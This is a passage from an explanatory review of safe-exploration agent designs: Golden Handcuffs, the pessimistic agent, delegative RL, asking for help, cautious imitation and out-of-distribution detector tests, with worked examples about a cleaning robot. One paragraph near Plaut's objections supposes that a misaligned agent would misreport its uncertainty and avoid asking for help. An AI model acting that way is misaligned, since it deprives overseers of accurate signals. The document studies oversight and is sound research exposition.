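A mentor takes over when the forecast is −1 or lower. With L = 999, the formula gives 1 − 1,000p, so the mentor takes over once p reaches 0.002. The trigger can't fire at a much lower probability, because real rewards are never negative and only the imagined disaster can pull the forecast below zero. A forecast of −1 therefore requires a disaster probability of at least 1/L, or about 0.001.

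The agent bases its forecast on following the best plan it can find, so the trigger fires and the mentor takes over only when every plan looks terrible. Suppose a familiar plan would earn 0.6 and has a 0.01% chance of endless disaster, while a novel plan would earn 0.9 and has a 0.3% chance. Their values are about 0.5 and −2.1, so the agent takes the familiar plan and the mentor doesn't take over. If the novel plan's risk were only 0.03%, its value would be 0.6 and the agent would choose it.

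The forecast also gives little weight to distant disasters. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before (a discount factor γ of 0.99), a disaster that starts 459 steps from now has about 1% of the weight of an immediate one. The later disaster's probability would have to be about 0.2 to guarantee that the trigger fires. The safety theorem partly avoids this problem because an event can be the action that leads to a later disaster, as with the 2020 agent.

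### What the agent does at each step

At step t, the agent does the following:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of an episode, that mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, with probability t^(−1/3), the agent starts a new episode. It picks a mentor at random, and that mentor acts for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. If no episode starts, the agent forecasts the value of its best plan, averaged over all its models. If the forecast is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action.
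4. Otherwise the agent takes the first action of that plan.

The random episodes are for learning, not safety. By watching a mentor for a few hundred steps, the agent can find out whether the mentor's way of working earns more than its own. The episodes grow longer but become rarer. The formulas give these figures for γ = 0.99, leaving out the safety takeovers:

| Step | Chance of starting an episode | Length of the episode | Share of time under a mentor |
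|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 460 steps | 4% |

Ebtekar and Cohen chose this schedule so that they could prove a bound on performance. At each step, they compare the value of leaving the agent in charge with the value of handing over to whichever mentor would do best from there, and square any shortfall. The expected sum of these squares over T steps grows no faster than about T^(2/3) × ln T, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero.

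This proof holds even in environments with traps, where the usual bound on lost reward is impossible, because it restarts the comparison between the agent and the mentors at every step. If the agent has already fallen into a trap, the mentors start from inside it too, so the mistake no longer counts against the agent.

The bound covers finite lifetimes, but it is very loose. With one mentor, L = 999, γ = 0.99 and a true world-model with prior weight 2^−100, the bound guarantees an average squared shortfall below 0.01 only after about 2 × 10³¹ steps. If the agent picks a mentor for only a tenth of the episodes, the main term of the bound is about 100 times larger.

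### How easily could a program stop here?

The proof uses stopping complexity to measure how remarkable a moment is, which makes it possible to specify which events the trigger catches. A moment's stopping complexity is the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it arrives and stops exactly at that moment.

Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, explain the idea with directions for a driver on a long road. "Take the Nth exit" needs more bits as N grows, but "Take the first exit after the first bridge" stays short however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because a driver at that exit can't yet know it is the last one.

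For the cleaning robot, the first night that bleach goes down the drain has low stopping complexity because a short program can detect it. An ordinary night may have no shorter description than "stop on night 837", and the number alone takes about ten bits.

Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) introduced this concept in *Universal probability-free prediction* and called it time complexity. They treat a law of nature as a list of the observations that would refute it. A moment has low complexity if some simple law would fail exactly then. For example, a moment when bleach goes down the drain has low complexity because the simple law "bleach never goes down the drain" would fail then.

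Fewer than 2ⁿ programs are shorter than n bits, and each can stop only once in a given history. So, as Andreev and colleagues show, fewer than 2ⁿ moments in any one history can have a stopping complexity below n. This allows a trigger based on novelty to eventually stop firing.

The proof uses a related quantity, the stopping probability. This is the chance that a program written by flipping a fair coin for each bit stops exactly at a given moment. Each n-bit program that stops at that moment adds 2⁻ⁿ to the probability, so a short program that stops then guarantees a high stopping probability.

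### Why the agent never goes first

The agent's models are all possible programs that could generate observations and rewards. Its prior is the one that coin flips would produce, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. Predicting with this mixture is called Solomonoff induction. The safety proof has five steps:

1. Take any program that fits the history so far, and any program that could stop at this moment. A short piece of fixed code can join them into a new model, in which the first program generates the world until the second one stops. After that, the reward is −L forever.
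2. The joined models have made the same predictions as the originals up to now, so experience hasn't counted against them. If the fixed code is k bits long, the agent must give immediate, endless disaster a probability of at least 2^−k times the stopping probability.
3. If the stopping probability is at least 2^(k+1)/(L + 1), the probability of disaster is at least 2/(L + 1). The forecast is then −1 or lower, so a mentor acts.
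4. The same argument applies after adding a proposed action to the history. When the agent is in control, its chosen action has a forecast above −1, so the stopping probability after that action must be below the limit.
5. Let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that can tell, for any history, whether event E has just happened. A slightly longer program can stop the first time it does. So if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant covering the fixed pieces of code, the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so.

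The third and fourth steps protect against different things. If something simple and unprecedented has just happened to the robot, such as a flood on the office floor, the trigger transfers control before the robot acts. If the situation is normal but the plan is new, the agent avoids the plan.

Unlike the 2020 theorem, this one allows no probability of failure. It covers every possible history, including those in which the agent saw misleading evidence. The earlier proof relied on the true world-model keeping enough weight, because its disaster scenario was a copy of that model alone. Here every model that fits the history has copies that end in disaster, so the argument doesn't depend on which model is true.

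### What does each extra bit cost?

Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the L that the guarantee requires. A larger L makes the agent respond to smaller probabilities of disaster and so defer more often.

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove an upper limit on how often the safety trigger fires, provided that real rewards are never negative. The proof treats fear as a budget. Good rewards keep contradicting predictions of disaster, so the agent can't go on making them indefinitely. If w is the prior weight of the true world-model, the agent's probabilities of a negative next reward add up, over its whole life, to at most ln(1/w) on average. For w = 2^−100, that is about 69. Including fears about later rewards multiplies the total by 1/(1 − γ), which gives 6,931 for γ = 0.99. Each firing uses up at least 1/L of the budget, so

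expected number of safety takeovers ≤ L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w).

With L = 999, the limit is about 6.9 million steps. The table shows how it grows:

| L | Largest K(E) + C covered | Disaster probability that forces a takeover | Limit on expected safety takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 9 bits | 0.002 | 6.9 million |
| 2²⁰ | 20 bits | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 billion |
| 2⁵⁰ | 50 bits | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ | 9 × 10³³ |

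These figures are upper bounds, so the agent might defer far less often than the last column allows. A smaller L might also be enough to prevent a particular disaster. But the first row probably covers no event worth worrying about, since the description and the constant C must together fit in nine bits.

The safety theorem also implies a minimum wait, so the cost isn't only a result of loose bounds. It limits later occurrences of an event as well as the first. The agent can cause the nth occurrence itself only if

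n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L / 2^(K(E)+C).

If L is 1,000 times the minimum needed to cover an event, mentors have to cause the first 36 occurrences. The robot might therefore have to watch someone mop the new meeting room 36 times.

The event "another step has passed" happens at every step and has a very short description. Suppose the designers set L just high enough to cover a disaster that takes 30 bits more to describe than this event. By the formula, mentors must then take at least the first 2.4 million steps, which is four weeks at one step a second. If the disaster takes 50 bits more, the minimum rises to about 700 billion steps, or 23,000 years, and for 100 bits it is more than 10²⁶ steps. A trusted program acting as mentor could take steps much faster than a person, but not fast enough to complete 10²⁶ of them in a practical amount of time.

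Rohin Shah's objection to the 2020 agent, that an agent safe enough to trust might always defer, also applies to the Golden Handcuffs agent. In theory this agent does stop deferring for safety, but in practice an L that provably covers a complicated disaster would leave the mentor in charge for longer than anyone could wait.

### Would a better description language help?

The number of bits in a description depends on the language and on what the reader already knows. Ebtekar and colleagues compare ways of specifying the text of *Hamlet*. The full text is long, but the title is enough for someone who knows where to find a copy. They propose giving Solomonoff induction access to all existing information and argue that choosing a suitable reference computer can make hidden constants like C small.

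For Golden Handcuffs, giving the agent access to an encyclopedia could greatly shorten the description of a disaster, because the agent wouldn't need to spell out what a human being is. But it would shorten the descriptions of harmless novelties too, so a given L would block more of them.

Designers would also have to be careful about giving an agent its history as background information. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a long run of zeros followed by an unknown digit. A learner that has predicted the zeros one by one becomes nearly certain that the next digit is zero. A learner that starts afresh with access to a record of the zeros must still take the possibility of a one seriously, however long the record is. By the same reasoning, an agent that received its past good rewards only as background information might still take the possibility of disaster seriously. To stop doing so, it has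 to predict those rewards and see its predictions come true.

### Is it an improvement on the pessimistic agent?

The two designs differ in several ways:

| | Pessimistic agent (2020) | Golden Handcuffs (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined disaster | Reward of 0, the bottom of the real range | Reward of −L, far below it |
| Use of models | Worst case over a set holding more than β of the belief | Average over all models |
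| When a mentor acts | The worst case is 0, or a mentor looks sufficiently better | The forecast is −1 or lower, or a random episode is under way |
| Safety guarantee | Holds with high probability, and depends on w | Holds in every history if L is large enough |
| Performance guarantee | Only in the limit | A bound for any finite lifetime |
| Mentors | One | Several |

Golden Handcuffs is simpler mainly because it doesn't need a set of credible models or a search for the worst one. It is an ordinary reward maximiser with an altered range of rewards and a rule for handing over control.

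Golden Handcuffs also has a less extreme safety bound. For a true model with weight 2^−100, an event that adds 20 bits and a tolerated risk of 1%, Cohen and Hutter's bound requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻³⁸. Golden Handcuffs has to respond to a disaster probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, divided by 2^C, which is a much weaker requirement unless C is more than about 100 bits.

The complexity of the world still affects how often the newer agent defers, but only through a logarithm. If the true model took a million bits to describe instead of 100, the limit for L = 999 would rise from 6.9 million steps to 69 billion. In the 2020 bound, the same change would multiply the required pessimism by 2 to the power of 999,900.

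Having several mentors improves performance because the agent learns to do at least as well as the best mentor in each situation. One mentor might be good at routine cleaning and another at dealing with spills. But the safety guarantee doesn't rule out any mentor being the first to cause an event, so they all have to be safe. Each mentor also has to cope with situations created by the agent and the other mentors, and Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers still need to study how feasible this is.

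### What the agent can't do

The trigger responds to novelty, whether or not the result would be good. Suppose no mentor has ever mopped the whole office floor in under 40 minutes. "The floor was finished in under 40 minutes" is a simple event, so with a large enough L the agent will never be the first to achieve it. It can't jump straight to 30 minutes either, because that would also be the first time under 40. Any simple milestone just beyond the mentors' record can therefore limit the agent's performance.

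The agent can still do better than its mentors by choosing their best actions more consistently and by combining familiar steps into results whose descriptions are too long for the guarantee to block. But many results people would want from a very capable system, such as the first cure for a disease, are fairly simple to describe, so the guarantee could block them. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that if an outcome requires superhuman performance that no mentor can achieve, the agent may not be able to achieve it either.

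They suggest using more powerful or more adventurous mentors if formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, can establish that the mentors are safe. This would work where people can write a capable program and prove it safe, but designers have no such mentor for a task that nobody knows how to do safely.

Cohen and Hutter note that the only stronger performance guarantee known for agents in general environments is that the agent eventually acts optimally in all of them, and that this guarantee rules out safe behaviour. An agent can't learn the best action in every possible environment without trying actions that are fatal in some of them.

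### Can anyone build it?

Nobody can run the agent as defined, because its forecast averages over every possible program. Some of these programs run forever without producing another observation, and no computer can always identify which ones. Designers could restrict the agent to events that a program can recognise quickly, as in the 2020 paper, but Ebtekar and Cohen say that it would still be very slow.

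They put more hope in neural networks, which may already behave somewhat like Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues review the evidence. For example, wide networks with random weights are disproportionately likely to compute functions that much smaller networks can also compute, which resembles a preference for short programs. Researchers have also trained a network on the output of random programs to approximate Solomonoff induction directly. But fitting those examples doesn't determine what the network will predict for unfamiliar inputs.

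That limitation matters here because a network can predict ordinary data well and still be badly wrong about an event with a probability of 0.002. The agent's real experience also contains no negative rewards, so ordinary training would tend to teach a network that they never happen. Designers would have to build in some predicted probability of −L, then make sure that it fell for familiar actions but not for new ones. Ebtekar and Cohen cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who trained a pessimistic reward model for chatbots, as a sign that training can instil pessimism, though in a different context.

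By late 2026, nobody appeared to have published a computable version of Golden Handcuffs or an experiment with it. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss it as a proposal, alongside the 2020 agent. Ebtekar and Cohen call for experiments to test whether some value of L gives an acceptable balance of safety and performance on real tasks. They add that even after a good experimental result, researchers would still need theory to predict whether the agent would stay safe in conditions the experiment didn't include.

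## Can an agent learn to need less help without a catastrophe on the way?

The proofs for the two pessimistic agents cover almost any computable world, but that generality means the wait could be longer than anyone would accept. Other researchers have assumed more about the world or the mentor and found simpler rules for when an agent should ask for help.

### Why trial and error isn't enough

Most theory about learning agents measures their performance by regret, the reward an agent misses compared with a reference policy, usually the best one possible. If R(T) is the regret over T steps, the usual goal is for R(T)/T to shrink towards zero as T grows. An agent can meet this goal and still make many mistakes, as long as they become rare.

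Suppose the cleaning robot gets a new charging dock with two unlabelled switches. One charges the battery and the other destroys it. A working robot earns 1 a night, and a robot without power earns 0. If engineers replaced a ruined battery every morning, the robot could try both switches and lose at most one night's reward, so its average regret over 1,000 nights would be at most 0.001. Without replacements, a robot that presses the upper switch first with probability p, and otherwise the lower one, has an expected regret of

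- 1,000 × (1 − p) if the upper switch charges the battery,
- 1,000 × p if the lower switch does.

Whatever p is, one of these is at least 500. The average regret in that case is at least 0.5 a night, and a longer life doesn't reduce it.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses a similar pair of environments to show that no algorithm can guarantee low regret when traps are possible. Earlier proofs mostly assumed that there were no traps or that the environment reset after each attempt. Some measured regret from whatever state the agent had reached, as the performance proof for Golden Handcuffs does, so a robot with a ruined battery could still count as doing well. Kosoy points out that algorithms that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter.

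The robot can't work out which switch is safe from its own experience, but it could ask the caretaker.

### An adviser and a finite list of worlds

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes both how the environment responds to actions and how an adviser would behave in it. The adviser has to be "sane", which means never taking an action that destroys long-term value and always having more than a small probability ε of taking a best action. The agent works as follows:

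1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current belief, and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still on the list gives the adviser some chance of taking that action. If even one gives no chance, the adviser chooses instead.
3. It updates its beliefs using what the adviser did and what happened next, and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cut-off η.

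At the charging dock, the robot has two hypotheses, one in which the adviser would never press the lower switch and one in which the adviser would never press the upper switch. Neither switch passes the check, so the robot asks the adviser. The adviser presses the upper switch, which refutes the second hypothesis, and the robot never has to ask about the dock again.

The number of questions is limited because each one is expected to provide a minimum amount of information. With N equally likely hypotheses, the agent starts with an uncertainty of ln N, and the expected number of questions is at most a constant times ln N / (ηε). A higher cut-off therefore means fewer questions but makes the agent more likely to drop the true hypothesis, after which it could enter a trap.

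Kosoy chooses the cut-off to balance these risks. If H is roughly the number of steps ahead the agent cares about, its average regret shrinks in proportion to H^(−1/4), while the number of questions grows in proportion to H^(1/4). Making H 10,000 times larger cuts the regret bound to a tenth and allows ten times as many questions.

The agent can do much better than its adviser. In an office without traps, even an adviser who acts at random is sane, and the agent would still learn to clean well. But with ten hypotheses, four actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound is uninformative until the horizon H exceeds about 32 million steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1 and ordinary mistakes carry no penalty. The proof also requires a finite number of situations, and a robot with a camera rarely sees exactly the same thing twice.

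### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows infinitely many situations. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who then chooses the action. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of these chances. A low average risk is therefore not enough, since an agent with a 99.9% chance in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds minus the agent's, and they want regret to approach zero as T grows.

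The agent never observes these chances, only the mentor's answers. To learn from an answer, it has to apply it to similar situations. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. The central assumption, local generalisation, is that for any two situations x and x′

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

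In other words, borrowing the mentor's answer from a nearby situation can add only a little risk, and L sets how much.

Similarity alone doesn't make the problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing a line of situations from 0 to 1 into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose L = 1 and there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds. An agent that asks only a few times has to guess in nearly every section and is wrong in about half. A wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the average risk per round is 1 in 80,000. Over a million rounds, the agent's chance of survival is about e^(−12.5), or 4 in a million, whereas the mentor would certainly survive. In general, if the share of rounds in which an agent asks tends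 to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1.

The solution is to assume that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern the agent could learn. The agent knows a class of possible mentor policies, and this class has a finite VC dimension. For a choice between two actions, the VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the policies could give every possible combination of answers. The situations the agent faces also mustn't be concentrated too heavily in a few places. If an adversary can pick them one by one, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

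The algorithm combines a standard method called Hedge with a novelty trigger. Hedge keeps a weight for each candidate policy and uses the weights to propose an action. The agent asks the mentor questions at random times, and Hedge lowers the weights of policies whose choices differ from the mentor's answers. The novelty trigger compares the current situation with earlier ones in which it made the agent ask and the mentor chose the proposed action. If the most similar of these is further away than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor again.

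Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the trigger limits how much each can cost. If a single number describes each situation, a million rounds give the following figures, leaving out constants and logarithms:

- about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most L/10,000,
- a total added risk of about L/100,
- about 100,000 questions.

An agent with a longer lifetime T makes more mistakes, but its threshold is tighter, so each mistake does less harm. For situations described by n numbers, the regret is at most a constant times T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T, and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

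### From survival to reward

An agent that avoids catastrophe might still never do useful work, such as mopping a floor. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that must earn reward over time and whose actions affect what happens later. They compare the agent with the mentor by running each separately from the same starting point. If the agent ruins its battery on the first night and the mentor doesn't, the agent's regret grows every night afterwards.

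The proof splits the regret into two parts, one from the agent being in worse situations than the mentor would have reached and the other from it choosing worse actions in the situations it is in. By moving into a worse situation, the agent can lose at most all the remaining reward, which is no more than T. So if the total risk of an irreparable mistake is r, the regret over the agent's life is at most (T + 1) × r. The avoidance algorithm makes r shrink towards zero as T grows, so the average regret per step, which is at most about r, does too. The agent doesn't need a separate rule for earning reward, or to observe the reward at all.

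This later paper also uses slightly different settings, with which the average regret and the share of steps spent asking both shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows that factor, again without constants and logarithms:

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | After a million steps | After a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

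When 100 numbers describe each situation (n = 100), far fewer than a camera image contains, the agent could still be asking for help most of the time after a trillion steps. It has to collect answers from all over the space of situations, which grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and suggest giving the agent a set of recorded answers before it starts. The table shows worst cases, and real situations may cluster in a much smaller part of the space.

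Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one is not guaranteed to outperform its mentor. It learns to copy the mentor's choices, so if the caretaker mops badly but safely, the robot may do the same.

### Abstaining when nobody can answer

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent without a mentor. In each round, the agent either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from that situation. When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what committing would have earned.

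Some caution is necessary in this setting, because an algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if extreme situations are common enough for the average distance to be infinite. But caution can't help if every situation is far away. Liaw and Plaut consider T rounds in which every situation lies at distance T. In one possible world, committing always earns 1, so an agent that never commits misses all of that reward. In another, a single attempt loses about L × T, so an agent that tries even once risks ruin. This is the problem of the two switches again, except that the agent has nobody to ask for help.

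Their algorithm therefore draws a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius of ln T, and abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and records the rewards it gets in each. Inside the region, it commits in every cell until the evidence shows that doing so is harmful. The radius limits the expected loss from any one attempt. With L = 1 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the radius is about 14, so one attempt has an expected loss of at most about 14, which the agent can make up over its lifetime.

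If the situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the average regret tends to zero. The regret from experiments inside the region grows roughly as T^((n+1)/(n+2)). The rest comes from good opportunities the agent may miss by abstaining outside the region, but the share of situations that fall outside shrinks as the radius grows.

The growing radius also shows how weak this notion of catastrophe is. Over a trillion rounds the radius would be about 28, so an agent with a longer life can accept a loss twice as large in a single attempt. That tradeoff makes sense for money but not for an accident that kills someone. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable if the lifetime is long enough, and suggest studying inescapable traps instead. The agent also has to know L in advance. If it assumes too small a value, the true loss inside the region could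 be far larger than planned.

### Asking with the leftover probability

Distances play no part in the design by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their agent only tries to act as a human demonstrator would, and it asks when its models of the demonstrator disagree. Suppose the robot has two models of the caretaker (the numbers are invented):

| | Mop | Sweep | Pour bleach down the drain |
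|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (weight 0.9) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model B (weight 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Weighted average | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Lowest probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the models' probabilities, so it pours the bleach away about once in 50 nights. The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model gives it. These probabilities add up to 0.8, so the robot mops on 50% of nights, sweeps on 30%, and asks the caretaker to choose on the remaining 20%, but never pours the bleach away by itself.

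A model is credible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all models ranked above it. With α = 0.01, model B stays credible until its weight falls below 1%. If model A is the true one, each night the caretaker chooses to mop multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.4, and sweeping leaves the odds unchanged. Eight such mopping nights rule out B. The caretaker mops 70% of the time, so the robot needs about 11 questions, which takes roughly 57 nights. After that it imitates the caretaker exactly and stops asking.

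The guarantee depends on the true model being on the list and staying credible. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if it is on the list, it stays credible for the agent's whole life with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is the model's prior weight. In the example, this lower bound is about 99%. As long as the true model stays credible, the robot can't choose any action with a higher probability than the caretaker would in the same situation.

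They also prove that asking becomes rare, by showing that the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over the agent's life stays below a finite limit. For the numbers above, the limit is about 116 million, and the actual sum is about 0.5 (57 nights at 0.2³ each).

The theorem about rare disasters is similarly loose. It limits the chance of a bad event under the imitator if the event would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator always in charge. For 1,000 steps of the example, it is informative only when the caretaker's chance of causing the event is below about 1 in 10^21,000. The bound is so loose because small differences from the caretaker's behaviour can add up over time, and the proof has to cover the worst case.

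A small simulation went much better than the bounds suggest. Cohen and colleagues had the imitator stand in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the travel agent's habits. A client would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching the client's tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. In this test the true model was among the candidates, which designers couldn't ensure for a real person.

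An imitator has no goal of its own, so it isn't meant to do better than its demonstrator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes using the imitator as a trusted policy that a goal-directed system must stay close to. Nobody has tested this, because the full imitator would take too much computation.

### How realistic are the mentor and the measure of similarity?

Every guarantee that relies on a mentor is relative to how that mentor behaves. If the mentor is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, an agent that also causes one has almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues respond that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to build the system.

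The proofs also assume that the environment doesn't change while the mentor answers. The Waymo cars that queued for confirmation during San Francisco's power cut show what can happen when it does. Benjamin Plaut, who worked on three of these papers, replies that an agent should act cautiously until help arrives, perhaps by doing nothing or following a fallback policy. That works only where waiting is safe, so designers would still need something like the recovery sets that Sinha and colleagues use for drones.

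Plaut addresses the shortage of mentors by arguing that one person could supervise many agents if each asked only when it was unsure. Plaut also thinks that nobody should deploy high-stakes agents without at least partial supervision, but expects commercial pressure to lead some companies to do so anyway, which is one reason to study abstention.

Similarity is probably the harder assumption to satisfy. Agents that use local generalisation don't need to know L or build a full map of situations, but they do need to measure exactly how far a new situation is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has. They give the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray, which would normally carry similar risks. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, the measure would have to treat the two spots as very different,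 so it would already contain much of the medical knowledge the agent was supposed to get from its mentor. Existing detectors are also poor at detecting differences in meaning, and in video-game tests a simple time limit was a better guide to when an agent should ask.

Another objection is that an agent with goals of its own might not want help. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. The reply is that asking for help is meant to be part of training, not a way to catch a hostile agent after deployment. If training leaves the agent unsure of its true objective, it has a reason to ask, because the answer helps it achieve that objective. The theorems don't show whether training can produce such an agent, because the rule for asking is built into the algorithm and the agent can't change it.

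## How often do detectors miss danger or raise false alarms?

An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations must first recognise them. Detectors make mistakes even when nothing is trying to fool them, and how much those mistakes matter depends on how rare danger is.

### Rare dangers and frequent alarms

Suppose 1 step in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of the dangerous steps but raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe ones. In a million steps, 100 are dangerous, and the detector catches 95 of them and misses 5. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 safe steps, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its 10,094 alarms are real.

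The base rate is the share of cases that are dangerous. If it were 1 in 100 instead, the same detector would raise 9,500 real alarms and 9,900 false ones, so almost half its alarms would be real. Tests in which half the cases are anomalous are therefore a poor guide to how often an alarm will be right in normal use.

Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other. To put numbers on this, assume that the detector's scores follow one bell curve for safe steps and another of the same width for dangerous ones. The error rates above then fix how far apart the curves are, and a million steps would give these averages:

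| False-alarm rate | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.6 | 0.4 | 99,990 | 1 in 1,005 |
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 81 | 19 | 1,000 | 1 in 13 |
| 0.01% | 60 | 40 | 100 | about 1 in 3 |

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance over all thresholds with its AUROC. This is the chance that the detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The imaginary detector in the table has an AUROC of about 0.998, but it can still raise a hundred false alarms for every real one.

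Alarm fatigue makes the lower thresholds worse than they look in the table. If a person needs a minute to check each alarm, finding 95 dangers at the 1% setting takes 168 hours. Someone who learns that 105 out of 106 alarms are false may start dismissing them unread. If that person dismisses half of the real ones, the system catches only about 48 dangers. The 0.1% setting would catch 81 if having far fewer alarms kept the person attentive. An automatic fallback avoids alarm fatigue, but at the 1% setting it would stop a robot that takes one step a second about every 100 seconds.

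A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates, made independent errors and examined only the 10,094 alarms, about 100 false alarms and 90 real ones would remain. But if both detectors respond to the same harmless anomalies, such as a change in lighting, most of the false alarms will remain.

### Faults in simulated machines

In tests, detectors usually perform much worse than 95% and 1%. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simple game in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. They trained one agent until it landed reliably, then fitted each detector to 30 normal runs. Next, they ran the agent 20 times with each of nine faults, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine and a gradual change in how the spacecraft moved. Each fault began a third of the way through the run.

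| Warning signal | Average AUROC | False-alarm rate when catching 95% of faulty steps | Average steps before the alarm (at most 334) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of several world-models | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Summary statistics of recent readings | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Probability density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
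| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Divergence from similar past runs | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Running total of deviations | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

If 1 in 10,000 steps were dangerous, the detector with the best false-alarm rate in the table would catch 95 of the 100 dangerous steps in a million and raise about 378,000 false alarms.

The averages combine very easy faults with very hard ones. The best AUROC was at least 0.998 for noisy, missing or scrambled sensor readings, but only 0.697 for delayed readings. In the delay test, the detector received the spacecraft's true state from up to ten steps earlier, so each reading looked normal by itself. The hardest fault, with a best AUROC of 0.636, changed how far the spacecraft moved, but only when its main engine fired. Small faults were harder to catch than large ones. When Mittag and colleagues scaled the spacecraft's movements at every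 step, the AUROC of the prediction-error detector rose from 0.608 for the mildest version to 0.927 for the strongest.

A detector can rank cases well and still raise the alarm too late. The prediction-error detector had the highest AUROC but was the slowest to raise the alarm, because its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal runs. Faulty steps usually scored higher than normal steps at the same point in a run, but often did not exceed that maximum. For the fault tied to the main engine, the alarm never went off before the end of a run. The false-alarm rates in the table came from a separate threshold, which the researchers set using knowledge of the faults that designers of a real system would not have.

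Some detectors also appear to work because their scores rise towards the end of every run, faulty or not. The faults began partway through the runs, so a detector that measured only elapsed time would seem to find them. To correct for this, Mittag and colleagues compared each score with the score at the same moment of a matching run without a fault. The AUROC of the signal based on divergence from past runs then fell from 0.901 to 0.539.

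### A stricter test

Four months later, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tried a new signal under tighter controls in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. The signal uses two learned models, one that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and one that predicts the current state from the next one. Some movements are hard to predict in either direction, even when nothing is wrong. The researchers hoped that comparing the two models would cancel out this shared difficulty and leave only what was abnormal.

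The study tested 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, including three walking or running robots and a simplified version of the game Breakout, with ten separately trained agents for each task. It set the severity of each fault before running any detector and fixed the three main comparisons in advance.

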